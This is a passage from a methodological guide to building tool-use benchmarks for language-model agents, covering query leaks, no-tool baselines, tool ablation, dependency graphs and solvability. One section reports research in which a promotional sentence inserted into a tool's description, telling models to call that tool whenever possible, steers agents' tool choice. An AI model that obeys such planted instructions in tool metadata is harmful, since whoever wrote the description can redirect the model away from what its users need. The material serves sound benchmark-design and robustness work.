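| TF-IDF (also matches words) | 47.8 → 32.9 | 39.3 → 24.6 | 40.6 → 20.0 |
| OpenAI embedding model | 57.1 → 47.6 | 37.6 → 29.5 | 49.1 → 43.1 |
| Embedding model trained on ToolBench | 85.5 → 67.8 | 77.8 → 54.0 | 66.5 → 52.4 |

After the rewrite, the word-matching methods lost 31% to 51% of their scores, while the OpenAI model lost only 12% to 22%. Much of the word-matching methods' success therefore depended on wording borrowed from the tools, but the rewritten queries still matched many of the same tools in meaning.

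Two examples in the rewriting instructions show why an author shouldn't just make the score as low as possible. In one, a user planning a gaming tournament wants statistics for "Dota 2 and World of Tanks", and the rewritten version has only "popular games". The tools would rank lower for that query partly because it no longer names the games. In the other, about a playlist, the rewrite changes the wording but keeps the list of steps, with the three requests in their original order and the second and third beginning with "Also" and "Finally".

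Some overlap is natural, so a ranking score needs a baseline. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026), a study of document search, checks model-written questions for copied words by measuring how often BM25 ranks a correct passage first. For comparison, it reports that BM25 does so for 22.7% of a set of questions written by people. A benchmark developer could similarly ask a few people who haven't seen the tools to write requests for the same needs. If BM25 ranks the correct tools much higher for the generated queries than for these requests, the generated queries probably contain leaks.

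### When the tools' own wording decides

Similarity between a query and a tool's description influences which tool a model chooses. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models a choice between interchangeable tools, using ten groups of five tools and 100 queries per group. Of the seven features it measured, this similarity best predicted the models' choices. But in a linear regression, all seven features together explained less than 40% of the variation, so much of it had other causes.

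The claims in a tool's description can affect whether a model chooses that tool. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 258 requests that each need one tool and gave models two copies of that tool, one with an edited description. They ran every request with the copies in both orders. The single edit with the largest effect added a sentence calling the tool the most effective for its purpose and telling models to call it whenever possible. With that edit, GPT-4.1 used the edited copy correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 66.9% and 8.5%.

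Combining several edits raised the ratio above 11 to 1 for both models. In a wider test with ten models, the combined edits had less effect, at 56.3% against 18.3%, while the added sentence alone reached 81.8% against 7.3%. Milder claims also worked on some models. GPT-4.1 used a tool described as "actively maintained" 4.3 times as much as the original, and Qwen2.5-7B used it 1.8 times as much. The version published that November, *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, extends the comparison to 17 models.

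The order of the tools also affects which one a model uses. When the two copies had identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 used the first one correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, and Qwen2.5-7B never used the second correctly. In August and September 2026, Li and colleagues tested five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, with two tools for placing an order that differed only in their names. All five chose the first tool in at least 92% of trials.

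A model can therefore pick the right tool for a query that leaks nothing, because the tool's description praises it or the tool comes first in the list. An author should search the descriptions for such praise and change the order of the tools between runs. Both copies in these experiments could do the job, so the results don't show that a promotional sentence would lead a model to choose a useless tool. The results matter most for close distractors, which a good test of tool choice needs.

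Li and colleagues also found that a parameter's name can influence tool choice in a way that no word-matching check can detect. They offered models two email tools that differed in the name of one parameter. Renaming `to` as `recipient_id` reduced the share of trials in which models chose that tool to 1% to 10%, while renaming it `receiver` left the share at 35% to 51%. The word "receiver" wasn't in any of the queries. The models probably treated `recipient_id` as some kind of code, which didn't fit the email address in the request.

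The format of a value can make one tool look more suitable than another. When a query gave a code repository as a single path, "cedar-labs/web-dashboard", instead of a separate owner and name, all five models preferred tools with two separate fields less strongly, and one switched to preferring a single field. In the umbrella example, a query that gave the dentist's location as two numbers would point to `get_forecast` even if it never used the word "coordinates". A program can include parameter names in the overlap check, but someone still has to look at the format of the values.

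### Asking a model to mark phrases

A language model can recognize synonyms and listed steps if it is given the query, the full list of tools including distractors, and the reference tool chain. The query's author should ask it to copy every phrase that reveals a tool, parameter or step, and to name what each phrase reveals. A program can then confirm that each phrase is in the query, and a person can judge in a few seconds whether it reveals what the model named. Hathidara and colleagues similarly require the model that checks their quiz questions about tools to state which check failed when it rejects a question, for instance because a tool's name appears in it.

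The difficult part is separating a leak from a clue that the model under test is supposed to interpret. A judge with instructions to flag anything that helps to identify a tool would flag even "umbrella" in (c), and would reject nearly every solvable query. It is better to ask whether a person with this problem, who had never seen the tools, would have used the phrase. For the umbrella queries, the answers should look like this:

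| Phrase | Points to | Would the user say it anyway? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "umbrella" | `get_forecast` | yes, it is the goal | keep |
| "on Thursday" | the date parameter | yes, only the user knows it | keep |
| "convert its address to coordinates" | `geocode_address` | no | leak |
| "then pin down the spot" | the second step | no | leak |

A model that wrote the queries may rate its own wording as natural, so the judge should come from a different model family. It also shouldn't be chosen on reputation alone. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, chose its judges after comparing the judgments of 23 models from seven families with human labels.

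A ban in the generating prompt, like MCP-Flow's, doesn't make this check unnecessary, since the generator may not follow it.

### Human review

People are the slowest and most expensive checkers, but they are the best judges of how a real user would talk. The reader should be someone other than the query's author, as in MCP-Atlas's second review, and should read the query twice. On the first reading, without the tool list, they mark anything that sounds like instructions to a machine. On the second, with the list, they mark ordinary phrases that fit only one tool. The order matters because "coordinates" seems much less odd to someone who has just seen `geocode_address`.

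Two people should review the same sample separately. If leaks are rare, the reviewers will often agree by chance, so the percentage on which they agree will overstate how reliable their judgments are. Suppose that, out of 100 queries, both reviewers flag 12, both pass 78, and each flags five that the other passes. They agree on 90%. But each flags 17% of the queries, so they would agree on about 71.8% even if they flagged them at random (0.17² + 0.83²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (0.90 − 0.718) ÷ (1 − 0.718) = 0.65. The five experts who reviewed ToolRet's instructions reached a kappa of 0.743.

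A low kappa usually means that the reviewers understand "leak" differently. They should discuss the queries they disagree on and make the definition more precise before anyone uses their labels to assess a program or a model.

### Testing a filter with planted leaks

Before relying on a model to filter queries, an author should measure its mistakes. One way is to take 40 queries that both reviewers consider clean and make a second copy of each with a known leak. Ten copies get a tool name, ten get wording from a description, ten get a parameter name, and ten get the steps in order. Because every leaky query has a clean twin, the filter can't do well by reacting to the subject. The author should not use any of these queries while writing the filter's instructions. An invented result might look like this:

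| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak planted | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Clean | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 38 | 42 | 80 |

Precision is the share of flagged queries that contain a leak, here 32 ÷ 38 = 0.84. Recall is the share of leaky queries that the filter flags, here 32 ÷ 40 = 0.80. The filter also wrongly flags 6 ÷ 40 = 15% of the clean queries. With only 40 planted leaks, the true recall could be from about 65% to 90%.

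The author should also count the misses for each kind of leak. With ten leaks of each kind, for example, the filter might catch all the names, nine copied descriptions, eight parameters and only five lists of steps. Its overall recall would be 0.80, but it would miss half of the lists of steps, which are the leaks that matter most for testing planning.

Precision will usually be lower on a real set of queries, because fewer of them have leaks. If 40 of 400 queries have leaks, the same filter will flag 32 of those 40 and 54 of the 360 clean queries. Its precision is 32 ÷ 86, or 0.37, so nearly two in three flagged queries are clean.

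Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged queries. Blankenstein and colleagues used the model Qwen3-14B to select from a list all the tools that could handle a request. In a test of 1,000 cases, it had a precision of 0.996 and a recall of 0.886. The high precision suited their purpose, because passing on a useless tool was worse than leaving out a good one. For a leak filter, recall usually matters more than precision. If a person reads every flagged query, a false alarm takes a minute to check, while a missed leak stays in the benchmark. If a program deletes flagged queries automatically, false alarms do more damage, since they may remove natural requests just for stating their goal clearly.

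Planted leaks are often cruder than the ones writers leave by accident, so the author should also run the filter on the 100 queries that the two reviewers labeled. If the filter agrees with each reviewer about as well as the reviewers agree with each other, these labels can't show that it is worse than a person.

The sample has to include queries that the filter passed. Reading only the flagged ones, as people did with the 348 hits in AppSci-Bench, reveals false alarms but not misses. Even if reviewers read 100 randomly chosen queries that the filter passed and find no leaks, up to about 3% of all the passed queries could still contain one.

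## Checking that a query needs tools and planning, and can be solved

A query that reveals neither its tools nor its steps can still be a poor test. A model may already know the answer, the calls may not need to happen in any particular order, or the final wording may make the query impossible to solve. Query (c), "Will I need an umbrella on the way to the dentist on Thursday?", has no leaks, but the checks in this section expose two other weaknesses.

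### Running the queries without tools

The simplest way to find out whether queries need tools is to run a model on them without any. The model's score is the no-tool baseline.

*ToolHop* (Ye, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured this baseline on 995 queries with 3,912 tools. The researchers started from existing questions that break down into at least three smaller ones with known answers. In one, the user wants to know on which day of the week the English inventor of the Richard Hornsby & Sons oil engine was born. A model has to identify the inventor (Herbert Akroyd Stuart), find his date of birth (28 January 1864) and work out the weekday (Thursday). The researchers then built one tool for each smaller question, with GPT-4o's help. Because the queries came before the tools, the reverse of ToolBench's method, no part of a query exists only to use a tool. However, few people would want to know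 the weekday in this example.

They tested 14 models in three conditions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | No tools | Tools required | Tools optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17.9 | 45.4 | 38.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.1 | 39.9 | 45.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 36.1 | 38.1 | 44.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 | 12.8 | 13.5 |
| Average of all 14 | 19.8 | 32.1 | 32.8 |

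Models answered about a fifth of the queries without tools, and newer models probably know more of the answers. Llama 3.1 8B gained nothing from tools, but it made faulty calls on 41.6% of the queries, so this doesn't show that the queries can be answered without tools. An author should therefore judge whether a query needs tools by the no-tool result, not by the gain from adding tools.

The baseline also depends on how much a model reasons. Claude 3.5 Haiku worked step by step on 64.9% of the no-tool queries and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on only 8.5%, which may be why the smaller model scored higher. An author who tells a model to reply with just the answer will underestimate what it can do without tools. Ye and colleagues also found that the Claude models sometimes answered correctly from their own knowledge after a tool call failed, so a correct answer after tool calls doesn't prove that the calls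 helped.

An average doesn't show which queries to remove. *RECON* (2026), a paper on agent memory, checked 1,604 questions individually. Three models from two families tried each question without the source material and could decline to answer. A question was flagged if at least two of the models got it right. The paper warns that these models' scores on the final question set are too low to serve as an independent baseline, because the filter had selected questions that the same models mostly failed. A published baseline should come from a model that took no part in the filtering.

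This rule works badly for query (c), because the answer is yes or no. If three models guess at random, at least two of them will be right half the time. In the real test, a model that calls no tools can also guess correctly half the time. The author could prepare two sets of data, one with rain at the dentist's and one without, and count the query as solved only if the model gets both right. A model that always recommends an umbrella would then fail.

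A no-tool baseline also needs reference answers. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (Treviño, Contant and colleagues, 2025) ran 575 queries with and without tools. With tools, GPT-4o passed 68% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67%. Without them, GPT-4o passed 29% and Claude 10%. GPT-4o may have known more of the answers, but the grading may also have favored it. The graders were also GPT-4o, and were given the query, any tool results and the response. Without tool results to check against, they couldn't easily distinguish a correct figure from an invented one.

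### Facts a model can't already know

Wang and colleagues required that questions for GTA's search tool be unanswerable without a search and have answers that don't change. Tying a question to a date or a source, as they suggested, does both. For example, an annotator could ask "What is the 2023 QS ranking of Tsinghua University?" but not where in China the university is located, and could ask for the Ma Po Tofu recipe on the BBC Good Food website but not for any recipe for the dish.

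The two requirements conflict in the long run, because later models can learn an answer that never changes. A 2023 ranking was recent when GTA's first results came out in 2024, but models trained since then may well have seen it. An author who relies on recent facts should repeat the no-tool baseline with each new generation of models. Facts that exist only in the test environment, such as the dentist's appointment, will require tools for much longer, provided nobody publishes the data.

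*ToolFailBench* (2026) describes a way to catch models that rely on memory. In 750 of its 1,000 tasks, a simulated tool returns a value that deliberately differs from the one a model is likely to remember. The researchers store both values to detect answers that match the remembered one. The other 250 tasks need no tool and test whether the model avoids unnecessary calls. The false values must be believable, since a model is right to doubt an absurd result.

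MCP-Atlas's authoring rules require every task to depend on external data. An expert also runs the reference tool chain in the test environment, and Bandi and colleagues list validating tool dependence as one of the chain's uses. This was careful work, taking an average of 4.6 hours to write, check and document each task. But a successful chain shows only that the tools are sufficient, not that they are necessary. That requires trying the task without them, and the main results don't include such a test. An easy partial check is to look for passing runs in which the model made no tool calls.

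### Removing one tool at a time

A query may need some of its tools but not all of them. The author can find out by removing each needed tool in turn. In the protocol of *Pixelis* (2026), a paper on models that reason about images, the researchers disable exactly one tool and keep the model, its settings and its budget the same. For the umbrella query, the likely results are:

| Tool removed | Can a model still solve the query? |
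|---|---|
| `list_calendar_events` | no, because it can't find the address |
| `geocode_address` | often, if it knows roughly where the town is |
| `get_forecast` | only by guessing |

The query's other weakness is that a model can answer it correctly without calling `geocode_address`, the step that makes the query interesting. A forecast usually covers a fairly large area, so a model that sees a Chicago address in the calendar can fill in Chicago's coordinates from memory. The author could change the forecast tool to accept only a station code, which `geocode_address` would return along with the coordinates. If the code is arbitrary and the model has never seen it, the model can't fill it in from memory.

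Testing every tool this way takes many runs. For 100 queries, with three needed tools each and three attempts per removal, it takes 900. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes a starting point that requires fewer. The researchers ran several agents on each task and treated a tool as critical if it appeared in every successful run. A tool missing from even one successful run is clearly not necessary, so only the remaining tools need the removal test, which shows whether they are necessary or just popular.

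Treviño and colleagues found that models missing a tool passed a higher share of queries when a person could easily do the tool's job. They removed a tool from each of 575 queries. In 261 of them, a person could easily do the missing tool's job, such as telling a joke or adding 1 and 1. GPT-4o still passed 44% of these, but only 11% of the other 314. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 41% and 9%. A test author, though, needs to know what a model can do unaided. For example, the paper counts multiplying 45,465 by 5,487 as a job people can't easily do, but strong current models can often do it without a calculator.

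When removing a tool causes a failure, the reason may not be obvious. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) distinguishes what a tool does from the information it gives the model. In tests of an agent that writes database queries, the researchers replaced a tool with a read-only substitute that gave the same information. In one case, removing the tool had seemed to make no difference because two large effects had cancelled out. In another, the tool had seemed indispensable, yet the agent did better with the substitute. If a model can solve a query once the tool's information is in the system prompt, the query needs the information but not the tool's action. That is fine for a look-up, but the query's author must then make sure the information isn't available anywhere else.

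### When the order is forced

Even if a query needs several tools, it may not need a plan. The order of two calls is forced when the later call takes an argument from the earlier call's result. An author can show this in a dependency graph, with an arrow wherever a result supplies an argument. The graph for query (c) is a single line:

```
list_calendar_events --address--> geocode_address --coordinates--> get_forecast
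```

Thursday's date is an argument of both `list_calendar_events` and `get_forecast`, but the model gets it from the query and the system prompt, so it adds no arrow. Compare an invented query that also needs three of the six tools: "What's on my calendar on Thursday, how much is 50 euros in dollars, and are there any flights from Oslo to Rome that day?" Its graph has no arrows:

```
list_calendar_events        convert_currency        search_flights
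```

Here the model has to select the tools, but it can make the three calls in any order or all at once. The umbrella query also needs three calls, but they only work in one order. The number of calls is therefore a poor measure of planning. The number of calls on the longest path through the arrows is a better one, and it is three for the umbrella query and one for this one.

A program can draft the graph from the reference tool chain. It searches the query, the system prompt and the earlier results for each argument's value, and draws an arrow if the value appears only in an earlier result. In TRAJECT-Bench's query about song lyrics, this would show that the user had already supplied the track ID, so the lyrics call doesn't depend on the calls before it. Someone still has to review the draft, because a short value like "1" can match by accident and a date may appear in several formats.

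The same search can reveal an underspecified query, since an argument that appears nowhere may be a fact the user forgot to give. Mao, He and colleagues (2026) run a similar check on the task graphs in *WEFT*, a paper on training tool-using agents. Every input must come from the initial state or from the result of an earlier task. The arrows in their graphs also cover changes of state, as when one task has to create a record before another can edit it. The query writer should add such arrows by hand, along with arrows for conditions. If a user says "Text Anna if it's going to rain", the message takes no argument from the forecast, but the model still has to check the forecast first.

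A graph drawn from one reference chain shows one person's solution. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a benchmark of 191 long tasks, based its graphs on the solutions of people who worked independently from start to finish. If one solver succeeds without an arrow that appears in another solver's chain, the task doesn't require that order.

In ToolHop, each tool needs the result of the one before, which exposes models that call tools without waiting for those results. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B made several calls at once on 70.1% and 75.1% of the queries, inventing the values they didn't have yet, and scored 26.4% and 25.0%. Qwen2.5-72B did this on only 3.8% of the queries and scored 45.4%. Its size may explain part of the difference, but the 32B model did no better than the 14B one. Queries made up of independent look-ups would not have exposed this problem, because it is efficient to make those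 calls all at once.

Many tasks that need several tools can be done in more than one order. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes WildToolBench, in which people label which calls depend on others and a program lists every legal order. In one task, a model must search for something and then investigate it. It must also create a slide, which it can do at any point. This allows five sequences, because the slide can come before, between or after the other two calls, or at the same time as either of them. A model gets credit for any legal sequence.

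Claude 4 Sonnet solved 54.8% of WildToolBench's parallel tasks, 31.3% of the sequential ones and 25.0% of those that mix the two. These percentages imply about 157 parallel, 16 sequential and 84 mixed tasks, so about three in five multi-call tasks test selection without ordering. The sequential score is very uncertain because each task changes it by more than six percentage points. An author who wants to measure planning should report the groups separately, as Yu and colleagues do, and include enough sequential tasks for a reliable score.

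### Tasks with the same tool sequence

A test can also contain many queries that need the same plan. Mao and colleagues have a simple rule for finding them. They write each task as a sequence of tool names and treat two tasks as redundant if one sequence is a subsequence of the other, meaning that it contains some or all of the same tools in the same order. Gaps are allowed, so (u1, u3) is a subsequence of (u1, u2, u3). They drop the task with the shorter sequence, or the later task if the sequences are identical. Applied to four invented queries, the rule gives:

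| Query | Tool sequence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Will I need an umbrella on the way to the dentist on Thursday?" | calendar, geocode, forecast | keep |
| "Will it rain at 12 Mill Lane, Whitby, tomorrow?" | geocode, forecast | drop (contained in the dentist query) |
| "Should I take a scarf to Saturday's match?" | calendar, geocode, forecast | drop (same sequence) |
| "Tell Anna what I'm doing on Thursday." | calendar, message | keep |

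The last query shares a tool with the dentist query but isn't redundant, because its sequence includes a tool that the dentist query doesn't use. Dropping a task whose sequence is contained in a longer one never reduces the number of tools covered, since the longer task uses all the same tools.

The rule filters training tasks, and an author shouldn't apply it unchanged to a test, where shorter versions of a task are useful. If a model fails the dentist query but solves the one about Mill Lane, the calendar step is probably the problem. GTA's queries reuse so few sets of tools that the rule would probably remove most of them. For a test, it is better to use the rule to label groups of similar queries, limit the size of each group, and account for the groups when calculating the margin of error.

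The rule also misses some duplicates. A query about a calendar, a currency and a flight has a different sequence from one about a flight, a currency and a calendar, even though both need the same three calls and the calls can be made in any order. Comparing dependency graphs instead of sequences would catch these duplicates.

### Solving the final wording

Solvability should be checked on the text that the model will receive. MCP-Bench sets a threshold of 9.0 out of 10, but the score is a model's rating of the task, possibly made before the rewriting. GTA's annotators ran the tools, but they already had the solution steps. A better check is to give the final query to a person or a strong model that has never seen the solution, with the same system prompt, tools and distractors as in the test.

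Whether a query can be solved has to be checked with the same tools the tested models will have, because an answer may exist that those tools can't reach. When generating tasks for *E-Bench* (2026), a model can query the database directly and run code. The models under test can do neither and have to reach the same result through ordinary tools. This is a good way to create hard tasks with reliable answers, but it doesn't show that the ordinary tools are enough. For example, if a search tool returned only the first 50 records, a model couldn't use it to count all 200.

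One success is usually enough to show that a query is solvable, as long as the solver used the tools and didn't guess. Failures are weaker evidence, because a model that solves a query 30% of the time will still fail five attempts in a row about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), making the query look unsolvable. After several failures, the author should give the query to a person instead of dropping it, because keeping only the queries that today's models can solve would make the test too easy.

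A query can be solvable in several ways that give different answers. To find such queries, the author can ask two or three people to separately write down what a complete answer should contain and what they had to assume, then solve the query and look at each other's answers. If the answers differ because someone made a mistake, the query may be fine, but if they all find the other answers reasonable, it is ambiguous. In MCP-Atlas's advertising task, one reader might expect a single best campaign and another all three that tie for first place. Bandi and colleagues acknowledge that some of the facts they require depend on how a model interprets an ambiguous query, so even a perfect model could lose points.

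Models can provide extra readings of a query with little effort, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they may all make the same assumptions, such as that an unnamed company is Apple.

### Missing facts and missing tools

It is tempting to just ask a model whether a query contains enough information. Treviño and colleagues show why this is unreliable. Their benchmark, FAIL-TaLMs, has 1,749 examples and 906 tools. Besides the 575 complete queries and the 575 with a missing tool, it has 599 from which people removed a necessary fact. "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?", for example, became "What is the weather?" The researchers also asked each model directly whether the query gave it enough information. The table gives percentages:

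| Model | Passed, complete query | Passed, fact removed | Noticed the gap | Passed without noticing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67 | 31 | 42 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 68 | 36 | 18 | 33 |
| Qwen-72B | 54 | 40 | 8 | 31 |
| Llama 405B | 53 | 25 | 11 | 25 |

GPT-4o failed to notice the missing information in 82% of the incomplete queries, and even Claude missed it in more than half. An author who relied on either model to find incomplete queries would leave most of them in the test.

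The last column is odd, because a query without a necessary fact shouldn't have a correct answer. The models may have inferred the fact in some cases, and the graders may have been too lenient in others, since a forecast for any city looks like an answer to "What is the weather?" Removing a fact by hand therefore doesn't guarantee that a query is underspecified. LHAW's method, which runs agents on the shortened task and compares the outcomes, is more reliable.

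Treviño and colleagues then let the models ask a person for help. Pass rates rose substantially when a fact was missing, but not when a tool was missing, even if the person could easily do the tool's job. A query writer can usually add a missing fact in a few words, but has to change the tool set or drop the query if a tool is missing.

### Vague users and checkable answers

One good reason not to make every query this precise is that real users leave things out, and a model that can handle only complete requests won't be much use to them. Yu and colleagues argue that ordinary user behavior is a harder test than artificially complex tasks. They based the scenarios in their benchmark, WildToolBench (ICLR 2026), on real user logs, had models play the user and the assistant, and had people check every tool call. The benchmark has 256 conversations with four tasks each, or 1,024 tasks.

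The user's intent is often spread over several messages. A message may leave out a fact given earlier, refer to something only as "it", or depend on a message more than two turns back. For example, a user might ask about the umbrella and the dentist, get an answer, and then write "And for Saturday's lunch?" This message would be underspecified on its own, but after the first question its meaning is implicit and it has one checkable answer.

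None of the 57 models got all four tasks right in more than 14.45% of the conversations. A rate this low is expected even from a model that solves most individual tasks. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Thinking, solved 61.0% of them, which would give about 13.9% perfect conversations if the four tasks were independent (0.61⁴). The results by position are more informative, with the same model solving 78.1% of the first tasks and 50.4% of the fourth. Later tasks rely more on earlier messages, but they also come after a longer conversation, so hidden intent may not explain the whole drop. No model reached 50% on tasks that depend on a distant message.

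Another way to combine vague requests with checkable tasks is to give the missing facts to a simulated user, as *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) does. One simulated user asks when a big game is without naming the sport or the team. If the model asks, the user says the question is about the Lakers in October. Claude Opus 4.8 did best across 2,620 conversations of three requests each, resolving 69.6% of all requests and all three requests in 39.8% of the conversations.

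This is closer to real use, but harder to score. The simulated user invents follow-up requests during the conversation, so different models face different tasks. Gholami and colleagues also rely on a model to judge success, though it agreed reasonably well with people (a kappa of 0.68). A few withheld keywords don't always determine a single answer; for example, the Lakers play several games in October.

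A query can therefore be both realistic and checkable, as long as the model can get the missing fact from a tool, an earlier message or a user who replies. If it can't, the query is still worth having, but it needs a separate score. WildToolBench includes tasks in which the model should ask for clarification, and the best of the leading models handled only 52.3% of them correctly. Such tasks don't belong in a single-message test of planning.

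Query writers can still vary how much a query spells out. Hathidara and colleagues write queries at three levels of ambiguity, and Mao and colleagues present the same training task in vague, partial and full versions with the same goal and success conditions. Reporting a score for each level helps separate how well a model handles vagueness from how well it plans.

### Keep, rewrite or drop

It saves money to start with the dependency graph and the no-tool runs, then have someone solve the query, and leave the removal tests until last. After any rewrite, the author should repeat the earlier checks, including the one for leaks, because adding a missing fact can remove an arrow from the graph, and naming a source can reveal which server to use.

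| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| At least two of three models answer correctly without tools | Rewrite the query to depend on data that exists only in the test, or drop it |
| The answer is easy to guess | Rewrite it, or test it with two sets of data that have different answers |
| A model succeeds without a supposedly needed tool | Keep the query if it still needs enough tools, and correct the list; otherwise rewrite it |
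| The graph has no arrows | Keep it as a test of tool selection, or rewrite it so that one call needs another's result |
| Many other queries have the same graph | Keep a few as a labeled group and drop the rest |
| Models fail, but a person solves the final wording with the same tools | Keep it |
| Independent readers reach different, reasonable answers | Rewrite the query, or accept all of those answers |
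| A fact is missing that only the user knows | Add it, or move the query to a group that tests whether models ask |
| The tools can't supply the answer | Add a suitable tool, or drop the query |
| The query needs its tools, has a forced order, and independent solvers reach the reference answer | Keep it |
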